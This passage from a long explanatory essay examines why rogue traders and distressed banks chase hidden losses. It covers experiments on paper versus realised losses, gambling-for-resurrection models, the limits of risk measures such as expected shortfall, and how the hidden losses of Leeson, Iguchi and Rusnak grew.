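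| Experiment | Chance of winning and payout | After a paper loss | After a realised loss | Gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imas | 1 in 6, 7 times the stake | +$0.23 | −$0.15 | $0.38 | under 1% |
| Merkle and colleagues, first | 1 in 6, 7 times the stake | +€0.04 | −€0.12 | €0.16 | 12% |
| Merkle and colleagues, second | 1 in 2, 2.33 times the stake | €0.00 | −€0.08 | €0.08 | 59% |
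| Merkle and colleagues, third | 5 in 6, 1.4 times the stake | −€0.04 | −€0.09 | €0.05 | 72% |

The first replication partly supports Imas. The gap was in the direction he predicted, though less than half as large, and it was statistically significant when the researchers combined their data with his. But the rise in risk-taking after a paper loss, which is the part that matters for rogue traders, hardly appeared. Most of the gap came from people becoming more cautious after they had paid their losses.

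One possible reason is that participants could get back to zero without betting more. Those with paper losses had lost about €2.67 over three bets. Since a win brought a net gain of six times the stake, a winning final bet of 45 cents would have recovered the loss, and they were already staking 78 cents. A trader who bets on the market at roughly even odds has to stake about as much as he has lost to get back to zero.

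The experiment also showed a realisation effect for gains. Participants who were ahead on paper staked 13 cents more on the last bet, while those who had received their winnings staked 9 cents less, a statistically significant gap of 22 cents. This suggests that an unpaid gain can also encourage risk, much as Kerviel's undeclared profit seems to have done.

The second and third experiments are harder to reconcile with rogue trading. The effect disappeared when the bet no longer had positive skew, meaning a likely small loss and an unlikely large win. Futures bets are usually closer to the even bet in the second experiment. Selling options, which Leeson did on a large scale, is more like the bet in the third, with frequent small gains and an occasional large loss.

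Only 22 people in the second experiment had paper losses, however, and some of them had lost too much to recover with the last bet. On average, those who could still break even raised their stake by 11 cents, while the others cut theirs by 38 cents. This fits the break-even effect, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Participants could also never stake more than €2, no matter how much they had lost.

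In *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, Nielsen (2019) let people choose between different kinds of bet, and they tended to choose bets with frequent small gains and rare large losses. They took less risk after a loss and more after a gain, and whether the result was on paper or realised made little difference. A theory of loss chasing would instead predict more risk-taking after a loss.

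*The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking* (Flepp, Meier and Franck, 2021) used player-card data from people betting their own money at a Swiss casino. It treated losses during a visit as paper losses and the balance on leaving as realised. Gamblers tended to take more risk after losing during a visit, but less on their next visit if they had left with a loss. An earlier working paper, *The effect of paper versus realized losses on subsequent risk-taking* (Meier, Flepp and colleagues, 2020), reported that gamblers took less risk on the next visit only after large realised losses, and that small ones did not change their risk-taking.

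A gambler who goes home settles his loss, but he also has time to calm down and may have less money to bet on the next visit. Either could make him more careful. Casino records are therefore stronger evidence that long sessions encourage loss chasing than that settling a loss stops it.

### A gambler who plans to stop

The economist Nicholas Barberis used prospect theory in a 2012 model to explain why a person might enter a casino intending to stop after a loss, but then keep playing. The model also uses the theory's claim that people give too much weight to small probabilities.

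Suppose a gambler can make up to five £10 bets on a fair coin and plans to leave as soon as she loses one. If she instead leaves as soon as she wins one, every possible result changes sign.

| Chance | If she leaves at her first loss | If she leaves at her first win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | −£10 | +£10 |
| 1 in 4 | £0 | £0 |
| 1 in 8 | +£10 | −£10 |
| 1 in 16 | +£20 | −£20 |
| 1 in 32 | +£30 | −£30 |
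| 1 in 32 | +£50 | −£50 |

Both approaches break even on average. With the first, she can lose at most £10 and has a small chance of winning £50, so the series of even bets becomes something like a lottery ticket. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, that chance, 1 in 32 or about 3 per cent, counts for about 10 per cent in her decision. Five tosses are still too few for the plan to appeal to someone with those parameters, but a longer series allows larger wins. Barberis showed that such a person could accept a bet as part of a long series even if they would refuse it on its own.

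Once she starts playing, her preferences change. If she loses the first toss, her plan is to leave with a £10 loss. But an even bet that could bring her back to zero now feels better than accepting the loss, for the same reason as in the first example. If she wins four tosses in a row, her plan is to bet again for a total of £50. That prize is no longer a long shot, and she would rather keep the £40. She therefore plays longer than planned when she is losing and stops earlier than planned when she is winning.

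Heimer and his colleagues tested this prediction with data on 187,521 customers of an online brokerage. The customers mostly bet on currencies through contracts that pay the change in a price. Whenever they opened a position, the brokerage required them to set the largest loss they would accept and the gain at which they would sell. They could change these limits later or close the position themselves.

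Forty-six per cent of traders most often planned to close a position at a smaller loss than the gain they were aiming for, while 32 per cent most often planned the reverse and the rest set equal limits. But once a position was losing, traders most often moved the loss limit further away, and they usually sold winning positions before they reached the gain limit.

These changes reversed the typical plan, which was to take frequent small losses and a few large gains. With borrowed money taken into account, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.46 points larger than the gain limit. Traders lost money on fewer than 40 per cent of positions, but their losses were much larger than their gains.

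News could have given some of these traders good reasons to change their minds. Heimer and colleagues removed that possibility in an experiment with 295 people by offering fair 50-cent bets with known odds. Some participants could make up to 26 bets and stop whenever they liked. Others first had to set binding limits on their gains and losses. Of those who set limits and chose to bet, 84 per cent planned to stop at a smaller loss than gain, and their average gain limit was more than three times their average loss limit. Participants without binding limits, by contrast, were more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

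This experiment is better evidence of loss chasing than the four-round experiments provide for even bets, the kind that resemble futures trading. But each stake was fixed at 50 cents, so it measures only how long people keep betting. A trader can also raise his stake, and the experiment cannot show how quickly he would do so.

Participants were 13 percentage points more likely to start betting when they could set binding limits than when they could only stop at will, which suggests that some knew they might not keep to a plan. In another version, participants could ignore their limits after reaching them. They were just as willing to start, but most then broke their limits. A bank's loss limit is binding only while managers know how much a trader has lost, so a trader who hides his losses by recording a false trade can ignore the limit.

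Barberis's model also predicts that people will stop early once they are winning. Leeson does not fit that prediction, because he returned to the hidden account after recovering his losses in July 1993.

### Whether a hidden loss stays on paper

If Imas is right that unsettled losses encourage risk, hiding a loss might be dangerous partly because it delays settlement. But Leeson's and Iguchi's cases do not fit his definition neatly. Barings paid Leeson's margin calls and Iguchi sold other people's bonds, so money had moved between accounts, yet both men kept betting.

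The money was not theirs, however, and nobody made them settle the total with their employer, so each still had a running total he could hope to cancel. We can reasonably infer that hiding a loss keeps it a paper loss in the mind of the person hiding it, even after the bank has paid.

In a passage quoted by StockCharts, Imas writes that traders seem to have caused some of the largest losses at financial institutions by hiding earlier losses while taking excessive risks to cover them. He cites this as anecdotal evidence. He comes close to the idea that concealment keeps a loss on paper, but he does not state it in the passage.

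None of these experiments gave participants a way to hide a loss. A direct test would take the same amount of cash from everyone, but make some people report their loss to a supervisor and let others conceal it. If those who concealed it then took more risk, concealment would affect risk-taking separately from whether money changes hands. Without such a test, researchers might call any loss that a trader chases a "paper loss" and any loss he accepts a "realised" one, which would make the theory fit every case but leave it unable to predict what a trader will do.

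The stock traders in Garvey's study ended every day with no open positions and a printed record of their results, and could start counting from zero the next morning. A trader with a hidden loss carries the same total from one day to the next, so even a slight tendency to chase losses could affect his trading for years instead of one afternoon. This too is an inference, because Garvey and his colleagues assumed, but did not test, that their traders started afresh each day.

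### Forced selling

If people chase a loss because they have not settled it, settling it for them should make them chase it less. Martin Weber and Colin Camerer tested a version of this remedy in an experimental stock market in 1998. In one condition, the experimenters automatically sold all of a participant's shares after each period. Merkle and his colleagues report that this significantly reduced the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners and keep losers. Participants had to decide whether they wanted a share at its current price, rather than whether to accept a loss on it.

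Data from real investors provide some support. *A Clean Slate* (Zhang, Imas and Clark, 2024) describes research by Meyer and Pagel on investors whose holdings were sold for reasons outside their control. Those forced to realize a loss this way were significantly less likely to reinvest the money than investors with paper losses.

A trader is unlikely to apply this remedy to himself. Imas found that participants with losing investments were reluctant to settle them and preferred to take more risk first. He suggests making traders exchange portfolios without warning, which some firms already do. Such an exchange may also uncover positions that the bank did not know about and so could not sell.

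Forced settlement may also work less well for the people who need it most. Zhang and her colleagues analysed nine bets made with imaginary money by each of 689 people who had gambled in the past year. After the sixth bet, about half of them went through the steps of withdrawing their remaining balance from one gambling website and depositing it in another. Among people without gambling problems, this lowered the next bet by about 7 per cent of their balance, compared with people who only saw how much they had left. It had no statistically significant effect on people with gambling problems or at risk of developing them.

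The differences between the groups could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that problem gamblers respond less. Rogue traders usually know their hidden balances very well, but the experiment suggests that knowing the size of a loss is not enough to change how people bet. People who had gone through the withdrawal were much more likely to remember their balance correctly, but those who remembered it did not bet significantly differently from those who misremembered it.

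## Why an insolvent bank or a trader with a hidden loss gains from risk

A trader with a hidden loss can do better by betting than by confessing, even if he feels no pain over the loss, takes no pride in his past decisions and judges every price correctly. Limited liability makes this "gambling for resurrection" possible, as it did for insolvent American savings banks in the 1980s.

### Savings banks with nothing left to lose

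Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money for decades as mortgages. When interest rates surged between 1979 and 1981, many thrifts had to pay more interest on deposits than they earned on their old mortgages. *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991) reports that the surge wiped out the industry's net worth at market prices. In 1981, 85 per cent of about 3,750 federally insured thrifts lost money.

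A government fund insured the deposits, so customers had little reason to leave a failing thrift. Regulators merged or liquidated some of the worst cases but let many other insolvent thrifts stay open. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, called these thrifts "zombies" and blamed Congress and the insurance fund for letting them carry on. It is unclear who first called their behaviour "gambling for resurrection", but Romer and Weingast treated the phrase as an existing one when they presented their work in May 1990.

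Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million and its loans are worth $95 million. If it closes today, the owners get nothing and the insurance fund pays $5 million. Instead, the owners make a fair bet that will raise or lower the value of the loans by $10 million.

| | Close today | Win the bet | Lose the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of loans | $95m | $105m | $85m |
| Owners receive | $0 | $5m | $0 |
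| Insurance fund pays | $5m | $0 | $15m |

The bet is worth $2.5 million to the owners on average, and it raises the fund's average bill from $5 million to $7.5 million. The owners would still want to bet if their chance of winning were only 40 per cent, because they would gain $2 million on average. The fund's average bill would rise to $9 million.

The estimated bill for the real thrifts grew quickly. According to Romer and Weingast, the industry's main regulator told Congress in late 1985 that the insurance fund needed another $14 billion to $15 billion. By the time Congress provided $10.8 billion nearly two years later, the estimate had reached $50 billion, and by 1989 it was $200 billion. Romer and Weingast think that gambling may have caused much of this growth, and that Congress allowed the gambling by delaying money for the fund and pressing regulators to be lenient. But property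 prices had also collapsed in the oil states, and some of the increase probably came from recognising losses that already existed, so the rising estimates do not show how much the thrifts lost by gambling.

### Gambling and looting

Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, argue that many owners deliberately drove their thrifts into bankruptcy because they could take out more than the thrifts were worth. They distinguish this looting from gambling, in which an owner takes large risks in the hope of saving the thrift.

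In their basic model, V is what the thrift is really worth and M is the most its owner can take out before anyone stops him. If M is less than V, he does best by running the thrift well. If M is greater, he borrows against the government's guarantee, pays himself M and leaves the thrift to default.

For example, suppose a thrift is worth $5 million, but bad loans that look profitable at first would let its owner pay himself $10 million. The loans will eventually lose $20 million. The owner makes them anyway, because he ends up $5 million richer and will be gone when they fail. The losses leave the thrift's assets $15 million short of its debts, and his $10 million payment raises the shortfall to $25 million.

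Akerlof and Romer cite the way many thrifts made loans as evidence for their argument. Some did not check borrowers' information or even require an application. A gambler should choose loans with some care because he wants them to be repaid, while a looter only needs them to look good until he has been paid. Careless lending is therefore good evidence that gambling is not the complete explanation, although incompetence can also cause it.

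In one 1988 deal they describe, the Southmark Corporation transferred a group of companies to a thrift it owned in exchange for property. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the swap. By 1990 it was clear that the companies were worth less than nothing.

Rogue traders look much more like gamblers than looters. Leeson and Iguchi gained some money for themselves, but very little compared with what they lost. They also spent years trying to win the money back, which a looter would have had no reason to do.

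### A trader who is £6 million down

Suppose a trader has hidden a £6 million loss and can lose £100 million in total before the bank's cash runs out. The bank will dismiss him if he confesses, so he instead makes fair bets until he has either recovered everything or lost the full £100 million.

Fair bets cannot change the average result, so his average loss when he stops is still £6 million. If p is his chance of losing £100 million, then p × £100 million = £6 million, so p is 6 per cent. He has a 94 per cent chance of getting back to zero, whatever the size of his bets.

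The trader's chance of dismissal has fallen from certainty to 6 per cent. The bank has the same expected loss as before, but it now faces a small chance of a loss that could ruin it instead of a certain loss it could easily absorb.

A trader may fear ruin more than dismissal, since he could go to prison. The table shows how much worse than dismissal ruin would have to be before he preferred to confess, assuming he would then lose his job.

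| Hidden loss | Chance of ruin if he bets | He should confess if ruin is at least |
|---|---|---|
| £6m | 6% | 16.7 times as bad as dismissal |
| £25m | 25% | 4 times as bad |
| £50m | 50% | twice as bad |
| £90m | 90% | 1.1 times as bad |

A trader who expects dismissal therefore has the most to gain from betting while his loss is still small, because he is likely to recover it. This makes gambling for resurrection a better explanation of Iguchi's early trades than it first appears, but the explanation depends on how he expected the bank to respond to a confession. Suppose he expected only a smaller bonus, and thought that a tenth as bad as dismissal. A 6 per cent chance of ruin would then have been worth taking only if ruin was less than 1.7 times as bad as dismissal.

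Real bets also cost money. Suppose these costs reduce the trader's chance of winning each even-money bet to 48 per cent. He can bet £1 million at a time, or double, staking his whole hidden loss each time. If he starts £6 million down and doubles, four losses in a row increase his hidden loss to £12 million, £24 million, £48 million and then £96 million, which nearly exhausts the cash.

| How he bets | Chance of recovery | Chance of ruin | Bank's average loss |
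|---|---|---|---|
| Fair odds, bets of any size | 94% | 6% | £6m |
| 48% chance of winning, £1m at a time | 62% | 38% | £38m |
| 48% chance of winning, whole loss each time | 93% | 7% | £7m |

Large bets work better for the trader because he makes fewer of them and stakes less money in total, so the poor odds cost him less. He can therefore have a practical reason to double even if he doesn't especially want to break even. His motive is hard to identify from the size of his bets, because a calculating trader and one who is chasing a loss may both stake what they have lost.

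The calculation fits some cases better than others. Iguchi's long run of trades looks more like the second row than the third, while Leeson's purchases in February 1995 were closer to the third.

### Fraud without a first loss

The trader in this example starts with a loss, but a mathematical model of rogue trading shows that a trader can gain from betting the bank's money even without a prior loss or any psychological bias.

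In the model, two risk-averse traders each invest part of a firm's capital in a different market and receive a fixed share of the results. Either can cheat by making a forbidden bet with all of the firm's capital. The bet is fair, with an expected profit of zero. It nearly always makes a small profit but very occasionally bankrupts the firm.

Suppose a firm makes a bet that breaks even on average and bankrupts it with probability ε. If the bet succeeds, the profit is 1/(1 − ε) − 1 of the firm's capital, which is close to ε when ε is small. A firm with £100 million and a 1 per cent chance of bankruptcy makes £1.01 million 99 times out of 100 and loses everything the other time.

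But a trader who manages £10 million of the capital can pass the whole £1.01 million off as the result of skill. The bet adds £1 million to his average result (99 per cent of £1.01 million) and subtracts £0.1 million (1 per cent of his £10 million). On average he gains £0.9 million, and the colleague who manages the other £90 million loses the same amount. If he managed the whole £100 million, his average gain would be zero.

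This explains why a sole owner never cheats in the model. He would receive the whole profit but also bear the whole cost of bankruptcy, so the bet would give him more risk and no higher return. He refuses the bet because he dislikes risk.

For traders who manage only part of the capital, there is a threshold. The model values managing x pounds at x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the trader dislikes risk. Let S be the firm's total capital. For a small bet:

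- The profit is about εS, which is worth εS × x^(−γ) to the trader.
- The risk of losing everything costs him ε × x^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

The profit is worth more than the risk if x/S is less than 1 − γ. With γ at 0.5, a trader making a single decision would cheat if he managed less than half of the firm's capital.

In the full model, traders can cheat at any time, which lowers the threshold because they can gain by waiting. Suppose both traders earn 10 per cent a year with a volatility of 20 per cent, have a γ of 0.5, discount the future at 10 per cent a year and expect to stay for three years. If one is honest, the model's formula gives the other a threshold of about 43 per cent. If both can cheat, their thresholds are lower, because each already faces the risk that the other will bankrupt the firm.

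A trader whose share of the capital falls to the threshold cheats just enough to stop it falling further. Poor results reduce his share, so they can lead to cheating even though the model has no hidden losses. Less skilled traders cheat more on average because their share falls to the threshold more often. When the researchers simulated two identical traders who each started with half the capital, about 95 per cent of the firms survived until the traders' term ended. The traders' cheating added no visible volatility before a bankruptcy, so watching their results would not have exposed it.

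The model fits the fact that Leeson and Kerviel were junior traders with little of their own at stake, and its bets resemble Leeson's option sales. But each bet in the model either succeeds or destroys the firm at once, so no trader builds up a hidden loss over months. The model therefore cannot explain why bets grow as losses accumulate. It also assumes that traders take credit for their illicit profits, whereas Kerviel hid most of his.

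Another of its results depends on the bets being fair. If shareholders care only about average returns and the two traders are equally skilled, they are indifferent to the cheating, because it costs them nothing on average. They object if the bets have even a small cost. Real shareholders also face possible fines and the cost of bankruptcy itself, so they have much more reason to object.

### Limits on risk that a trader can satisfy

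Banks try to prevent large bets by limiting measured risk. One common measure is value at risk. At the 1 per cent level, this is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1 per cent of the time. Another, expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases.

In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) asked whether such limits restrain a trader who is nearly indifferent to extreme losses. They assumed that his dislike of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself. Prospect theory's value function has this property, and they point out that ordinary self-interest under limited liability does too.

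The table compares three bets that each earn a fee for taking on the risk of a rare loss. It leaves out the fee and uses the 1 per cent level for both measures.

| Chance of loss | Size of loss | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | £2m | £0 | £1m |
| 1 in 10,000 | £100m | £0 | £1m |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £10bn | £0 | £1m |

Value at risk is zero for all three bets because each loss happens less than 1 per cent of the time. Expected shortfall counts the losses, but it is the same for all three because the larger losses are less likely. A trader who would lose his job after any of the three losses prefers the last bet, because its loss is the least likely.

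He can also charge more for it. The average loss is £10,000 in every row, but people often pay more than the average loss for insurance against a disaster. Armstrong and Brigo assumed that as the insured disasters become more extreme, this extra payment grows without limit relative to the average loss. The trader can then sell protection against ever rarer and larger disasters and use the fees to buy gains in all other circumstances. They proved that, under this assumption, he can do just as well with an expected shortfall limit as without one.

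Their proof also assumes a complete market, in which a trader can buy or sell any pattern of gains and losses at a known price. In practice, nobody would buy £10 billion of protection from a trader whose bank obviously couldn't pay out. Armstrong and Brigo dropped this assumption in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2020). They found that if returns follow a bell curve and the trader can combine only a fixed set of assets, a 1 per cent expected shortfall limit fails only when an investment offers implausibly good returns for its risk.

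For options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, however, whether limits worked depended heavily on which model of extreme price movements the risk manager used. Under some plausible models, even very strict limits failed. These calculations still assume that the trader can buy or sell unlimited quantities at the same price, so they probably overstate how badly real limits would fail.

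The 2017 result also applies the limit only once, to the final value of the portfolio, whereas banks usually check risk every day. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, therefore applied the limit continuously. They found that a sufficiently strict limit restrains a trader who can only buy and sell the underlying asset, because it caps the size of his position. They argue that the limit can still fail if he can trade derivatives, because he can pass every check by repeatedly swapping one option that has a tiny chance of an enormous loss for another.

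Armstrong and Brigo suggest a limit that weights very large losses more than proportionally. The £10 billion loss in the last row of the table would then count far more than a hundred times as much as the £100 million loss, and the trader could no longer offset its size by making it less likely.

All of these results assume that the risk manager can see the trader's positions. Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli hid theirs, so a better measure of risk would not have been enough to stop them. The results are more relevant to a trader who chooses positions that look safe and doesn't hide them.

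### What distressed American banks did

In their slides *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, prepared for a 2019 conference, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz present evidence that contradicts the common belief among economists that troubled banks gamble. They quote an earlier paper that called such gambling typical of banks in distress.

Their fuller paper, *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020), uses the quarterly reports of American commercial banks from 1985 to 1994 and from 2005 to 2014. Each period includes a banking crisis. The researchers counted a bank as distressed if it was in the lowest tenth for both equity as a share of assets and Z-score. Equity is what would be left for the owners after the bank had paid its debts. The Z-score compares a bank's equity and earnings with how much its earnings fluctuate. About 4 per cent of the quarterly reports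 in the first period and 3 per cent in the second came from distressed banks. The usual rate of failure within three years was about 2 per cent, but distressed banks were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to fail than others.

Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks, on average, did the opposite of what gambling banks should do, which is to attract more deposits, make riskier loans and pay out what they can to their owners. In the first period, distressed banks cut their total assets by 8.3 per cent, their loans by 8.9 per cent and their deposits by 9.3 per cent over the following year, relative to other banks. They also paid slightly lower interest on deposits. The cuts were similar in the second period, and those in assets and deposits were larger during the financial crisis.

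The distressed banks also strengthened their finances. In normal times, their ratio of equity to assets rose by about 0.8 percentage points more than that of other banks. This is a large difference, because their equity averaged only 4.3 per cent of assets in the first period and 5.7 per cent in the second. They cut dividends by 25.5 per cent in the first period and 30.5 per cent in the second. Their earnings became steadier, and their Z-scores more than doubled in the first period.

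These comparisons leave out banks that failed within the year, so they might cover only the careful survivors. The researchers checked this by following banks for a single quarter and by looking separately at those that later failed. The banks that failed had also cut their assets, debts and staff, although heavy losses still reduced their equity. In the first period, however, distressed banks that later failed paid higher interest on deposits than those that survived, which is consistent with gambling.

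This is strong evidence that the typical distressed bank does not gamble, but weaker evidence about the thrifts that gave rise to the phrase, because the data cover commercial banks. The average can also fall when a few banks are reckless, and a few may be enough to cause most of the losses. Ben-David and colleagues think it likely that some distressed banks took more risk, and they note that banks might have cut risk even further without the incentive to gamble.

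Other studies they cite disagree with one another. One found that American banks tended to choose riskier assets after their share prices slumped. Another found that banks with heavy losses from the 2014 fall in oil prices reduced their borrowing. In Italy, about a third of the banks whose profits dropped sharply later recovered, and these were the banks that had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. A bank that wants to survive may therefore do better by taking less risk, a possibility that the simple arithmetic of a single large bet leaves out.

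### Open and hidden distress

Unlike a rogue trader's losses, a distressed bank's troubles are usually known to other people. Uninsured depositors can withdraw their money, and other banks can refuse to trade with it. Regulators can stop dividends or replace the managers. The managers also have reputations to protect, and may find another job more easily after shrinking a bank than after ruining it.

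A trader with a hidden loss faces none of this pressure until someone finds the loss. He can keep borrowing from his employer on the same terms, because the employer thinks he is making money. Unlike a bank, he cannot make himself safer by shrinking, because cutting his position would leave the loss in place. A bank can rebuild its equity from ordinary profits over several years, but a trader would have to earn real profits and keep them out of the official results until they covered the loss.

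Ben-David and colleagues doubt that distressed banks cut the risks outsiders could see while adding hidden ones, because the banks would have had to fool several measures of risk at once, as well as the firms they traded with. Loans to the banks' own executives, which might have been a way to take hidden risks, also fell. But rogue traders did fool their employers' measures for months or years, so a bank's records may not be a reliable guide to what a trader inside it is doing.

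The thrifts show that knowing about a bank's distress is not enough to prevent gambling. Regulators knew that many thrifts were insolvent but let them keep operating. A 1991 law then required American regulators to step in sooner when a bank's equity ran low. Relative to healthier banks, distressed commercial banks rebuilt their equity more than 50 per cent faster after the law than before it. This suggests that the threat of intervention matters as well as knowledge of the problem. But the faster pace did not continue from 2005 to 2014, when the law still applied, so something else may have caused part of the change.

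American banks were in partly hidden distress in 2022. Interest rates rose sharply, and the banks' assets lost $2.2 trillion in value, according to a ProMarket article by one of the researchers who studied the losses. Banks could have protected themselves with hedges, which are contracts that gain value when other assets lose it, but those with the most vulnerable funding sold or reduced the hedges they had. The researchers compared this with gambling for resurrection, because the banks' owners would gain if rates fell, while creditors and the deposit insurer would bear much of the loss if rates rose further.

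Selling a hedge that had gained value also let a bank report a profit. A later version of the research, *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), no longer mentions gambling in its title and puts more weight on accounting. Granja and colleagues found that banks had hedged only about 6 per cent of their assets and relied on a rule that let them value bonds at their original cost if they planned to hold them to maturity. This kept the losses out of the banks' reported equity, although readers could find them in the notes to the accounts.

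A bank that sells a hedge to report a profit takes on more risk whether or not it hopes a fall in interest rates will rescue it, so its motive is uncertain. Leeson's motive for selling options is also uncertain, because he needed the cash the sales brought in.

Hidden losses differ from open ones in ways that give good reason to expect more gambling when a loss is hidden, but nobody has compared otherwise similar banks or traders with each kind of loss. The evidence on distressed banks cannot confirm this expectation, though it does show that most organisations do not gamble just because they are close to ruin.

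### Leaders who are losing a war

Political scientists have applied the same reasoning to wars. A head of state usually knows more than the public about whether a war was justified and how it is going. Downs and Rocke (1994) used a formal model in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* to study how the public can control such a leader.

Voters who cannot judge a leader's decisions directly can judge the result, and remove any leader who loses a war. This threat discourages leaders from starting reckless wars, but it also gives them a reason to continue a war that is going badly. Suppose a leader is certain to lose office by accepting defeat now, but has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and so of staying in office, by fighting for another year. Soldiers and taxpayers would bear most of the losses from continuing. The public might prefer to settle, but it cannot easily promise to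 forgive the leader without weakening the threat that discourages reckless wars.

Researchers later tested whether the punishment leaders expect affects how they fight. The political scientist Hein Goemans argued that the incentive to gamble is strongest in partly repressive states, where leaders risk exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat. After such a defeat, democratic leaders usually lose only their office, and highly repressive rulers can often stay in power. Goemans used Germany in the First World War as a main example. Its leaders expanded their war aims as their prospects worsened, and in 1917 they gambled on unrestricted submarine warfare, which helped bring the United States into the war.

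The German case fits the theory, but the leaders may simply have been too optimistic, which could have led them to the same decision as having nothing left to lose. They believed that submarines might defeat Britain before American troops could arrive in large numbers.

Sarah Croco, another political scientist, compared leaders who shared responsibility for entering a war with those who inherited it. She found that people at home tended to punish a leader for losing only if that leader shared responsibility for the war. A leader who inherited a losing war can therefore end it with less risk of punishment.

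Escalation of commitment makes a similar prediction, that the people who made the original decision will find it hardest to stop. But the leaders in Croco's research could lose office for a failure they had caused, which gave them a reason to continue that Staw's students did not have. If a bank punishes a trader more for his own bad bet than for a clerk's mistake, he too may keep betting to avoid the punishment, even if his pride is not at stake.

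## What earlier discovery and easier confession would save

A bank can limit a hidden loss by finding it sooner or by making confession easy enough that the trader reports it himself. How much either helps depends on how fast hidden losses grow and how traders react when they expect someone to check.

### How fast the losses grew

Doubling times let readers compare losses of very different sizes. Leeson's hidden loss rose from £23 million to £208 million during 1994, which is about 3.2 doublings, or one every 3.8 months.

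The table shows the same calculation for Iguchi, Klein and another trader, John Rusnak. Rusnak traded currencies at Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks, and invented options contracts to hide losses that came mainly from bets on the yen. Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), which the Irish bank commissioned, put the total loss at $691.2 million.

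| Trader and period | Hidden loss at start | Hidden loss at end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iguchi, 1984 to 1989 | $0.2m | $575m | 5 months |
| Iguchi, 1989 to 1995 | $575m | $1.1bn | 6 to 7 years |
| Iguchi, whole period | $0.2m | $1.1bn | 11 months |
| Leeson, 1993 | £2m | £23m | 3.4 months |
| Leeson, 1994 | £23m | £208m | 3.8 months |
| Leeson, January and February 1995 | £208m | £827m | 1 month |
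| Rusnak, 1998 and 1999 | $29.1m | $89.8m | 15 months |
| Rusnak, 2000 | $89.8m | $300.8m | 7 months |
| Rusnak, 2001 | $300.8m | $674m | 10 months |
| Rusnak, 1 January to 8 February 2002 | $674m | $691.2m | 3 years |
| Klein, June 2020 to February 2022 | unknown | $57.8m | unknown |

The Barings figures come from the British inquiry. Promontory gives Rusnak's losses from the end of 1999, and The Irish Times' *Five year run of foreign exchange losses raise fundamental questions over controls* reports the bank's figure for 1997. Iguchi's figures are rougher, combining Time's estimate of his first loss with the 1989 total in WilmerHale's *Rogue Traders* (2008), a law firm's survey of such cases. Ni Mathghamhna's *Rogues' Gallery* starts from a $70,000 loss in 1983, which would shorten his overall doubling time by less than a month.

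Yearly averages hide large changes in how fast Leeson's hidden loss grew. If Kuprianov is right that it stayed at £2 million until October 1993, it doubled more than three times in the next three months. In early 1995 it grew at about its usual pace until 6 February, when Kuprianov puts it at £253 million, and then doubled about every twelve days for the next three weeks.

Rusnak's losses grew faster when he found a new source of cash. During 2001 he sold real options and entered false trades that removed the bank's obligations from its records. By the end of the year the missing obligations totaled $380.8 million, slightly more than his hidden loss had grown that year. Leeson also depended on outside cash. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, by the time Barings collapsed, it had sent its Singapore subsidiary twice the group's capital.

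Klein's doubling time is unknown because the regulator did not publish the size of his loss in June 2020. If the loss was $1 million then, it doubled every 3.4 months, and if it was $10 million, every eight months. In November 2021 he cancelled a batch of false trades and entered 23 new ones, which changed past results by more than $50 million. Most of the loss may therefore have existed three months before the bank found it, although the $50 million figure could include entries that partly cancelled each other out.

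### What the delays cost

The Singapore inspectors estimated that stopping Leeson a month earlier, at the end of January 1995, would have cut the loss to about a quarter, which implies a loss of roughly £207 million. The hidden loss at New Year was almost exactly that, so stopping him then would have saved very little more. Brown and Steenbeek report the inspectors' view that Barings could probably have survived a loss of that size.

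The Reserve Bank of Australia also thinks Barings might have survived if it had discovered the loss at the end of 1994. The Reserve Bank puts the group's recorded capital then at about £350 million. Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after setting aside the same amount for bonuses, so the hidden loss was about equal to that year's reported profit before bonuses.

Discovery would have helped only if the person who found the loss had stopped the trading. Brown and Steenbeek cite Kane and DeTrask's suggestion that Barings' managers may have known about Leeson's bets and let them grow because they saw no other way to avoid disaster. The British inquiry found instead that nobody had noticed the true position. In a statement recorded in Hansard, the Chancellor blamed this on failed controls and managerial confusion. But managers can learn of a hidden loss and keep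 hiding it, as Daiwa's executives did.

Allied Irish Banks missed a warning about Allfirst in late May 2001, when someone in the currency market told the Irish bank that Allfirst was trading very heavily. The Irish bank's chief executive telephoned Allfirst's treasurer, who said that there had been no unusual transactions and that daily turnover averaged $159 million. From mid-June the treasurer received daily reports that sometimes showed turnover of nearly $4 billion. If the hidden loss grew evenly through 2001, it was about $420 million when the chief executive called and grew by another $270 million afterwards.

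In early December the bank again came close to finding the fraud. A supervisor noticed two options trades that nobody had confirmed with the other party, and says he told an employee to confirm them and all similar trades. The employee remembers only being told to look into it. Nobody telephoned the supposed counterparties until the end of January, when they said they had no such options. In the meantime, Rusnak's manager had estimated that closing all of Rusnak's positions at once would cost $500,000.

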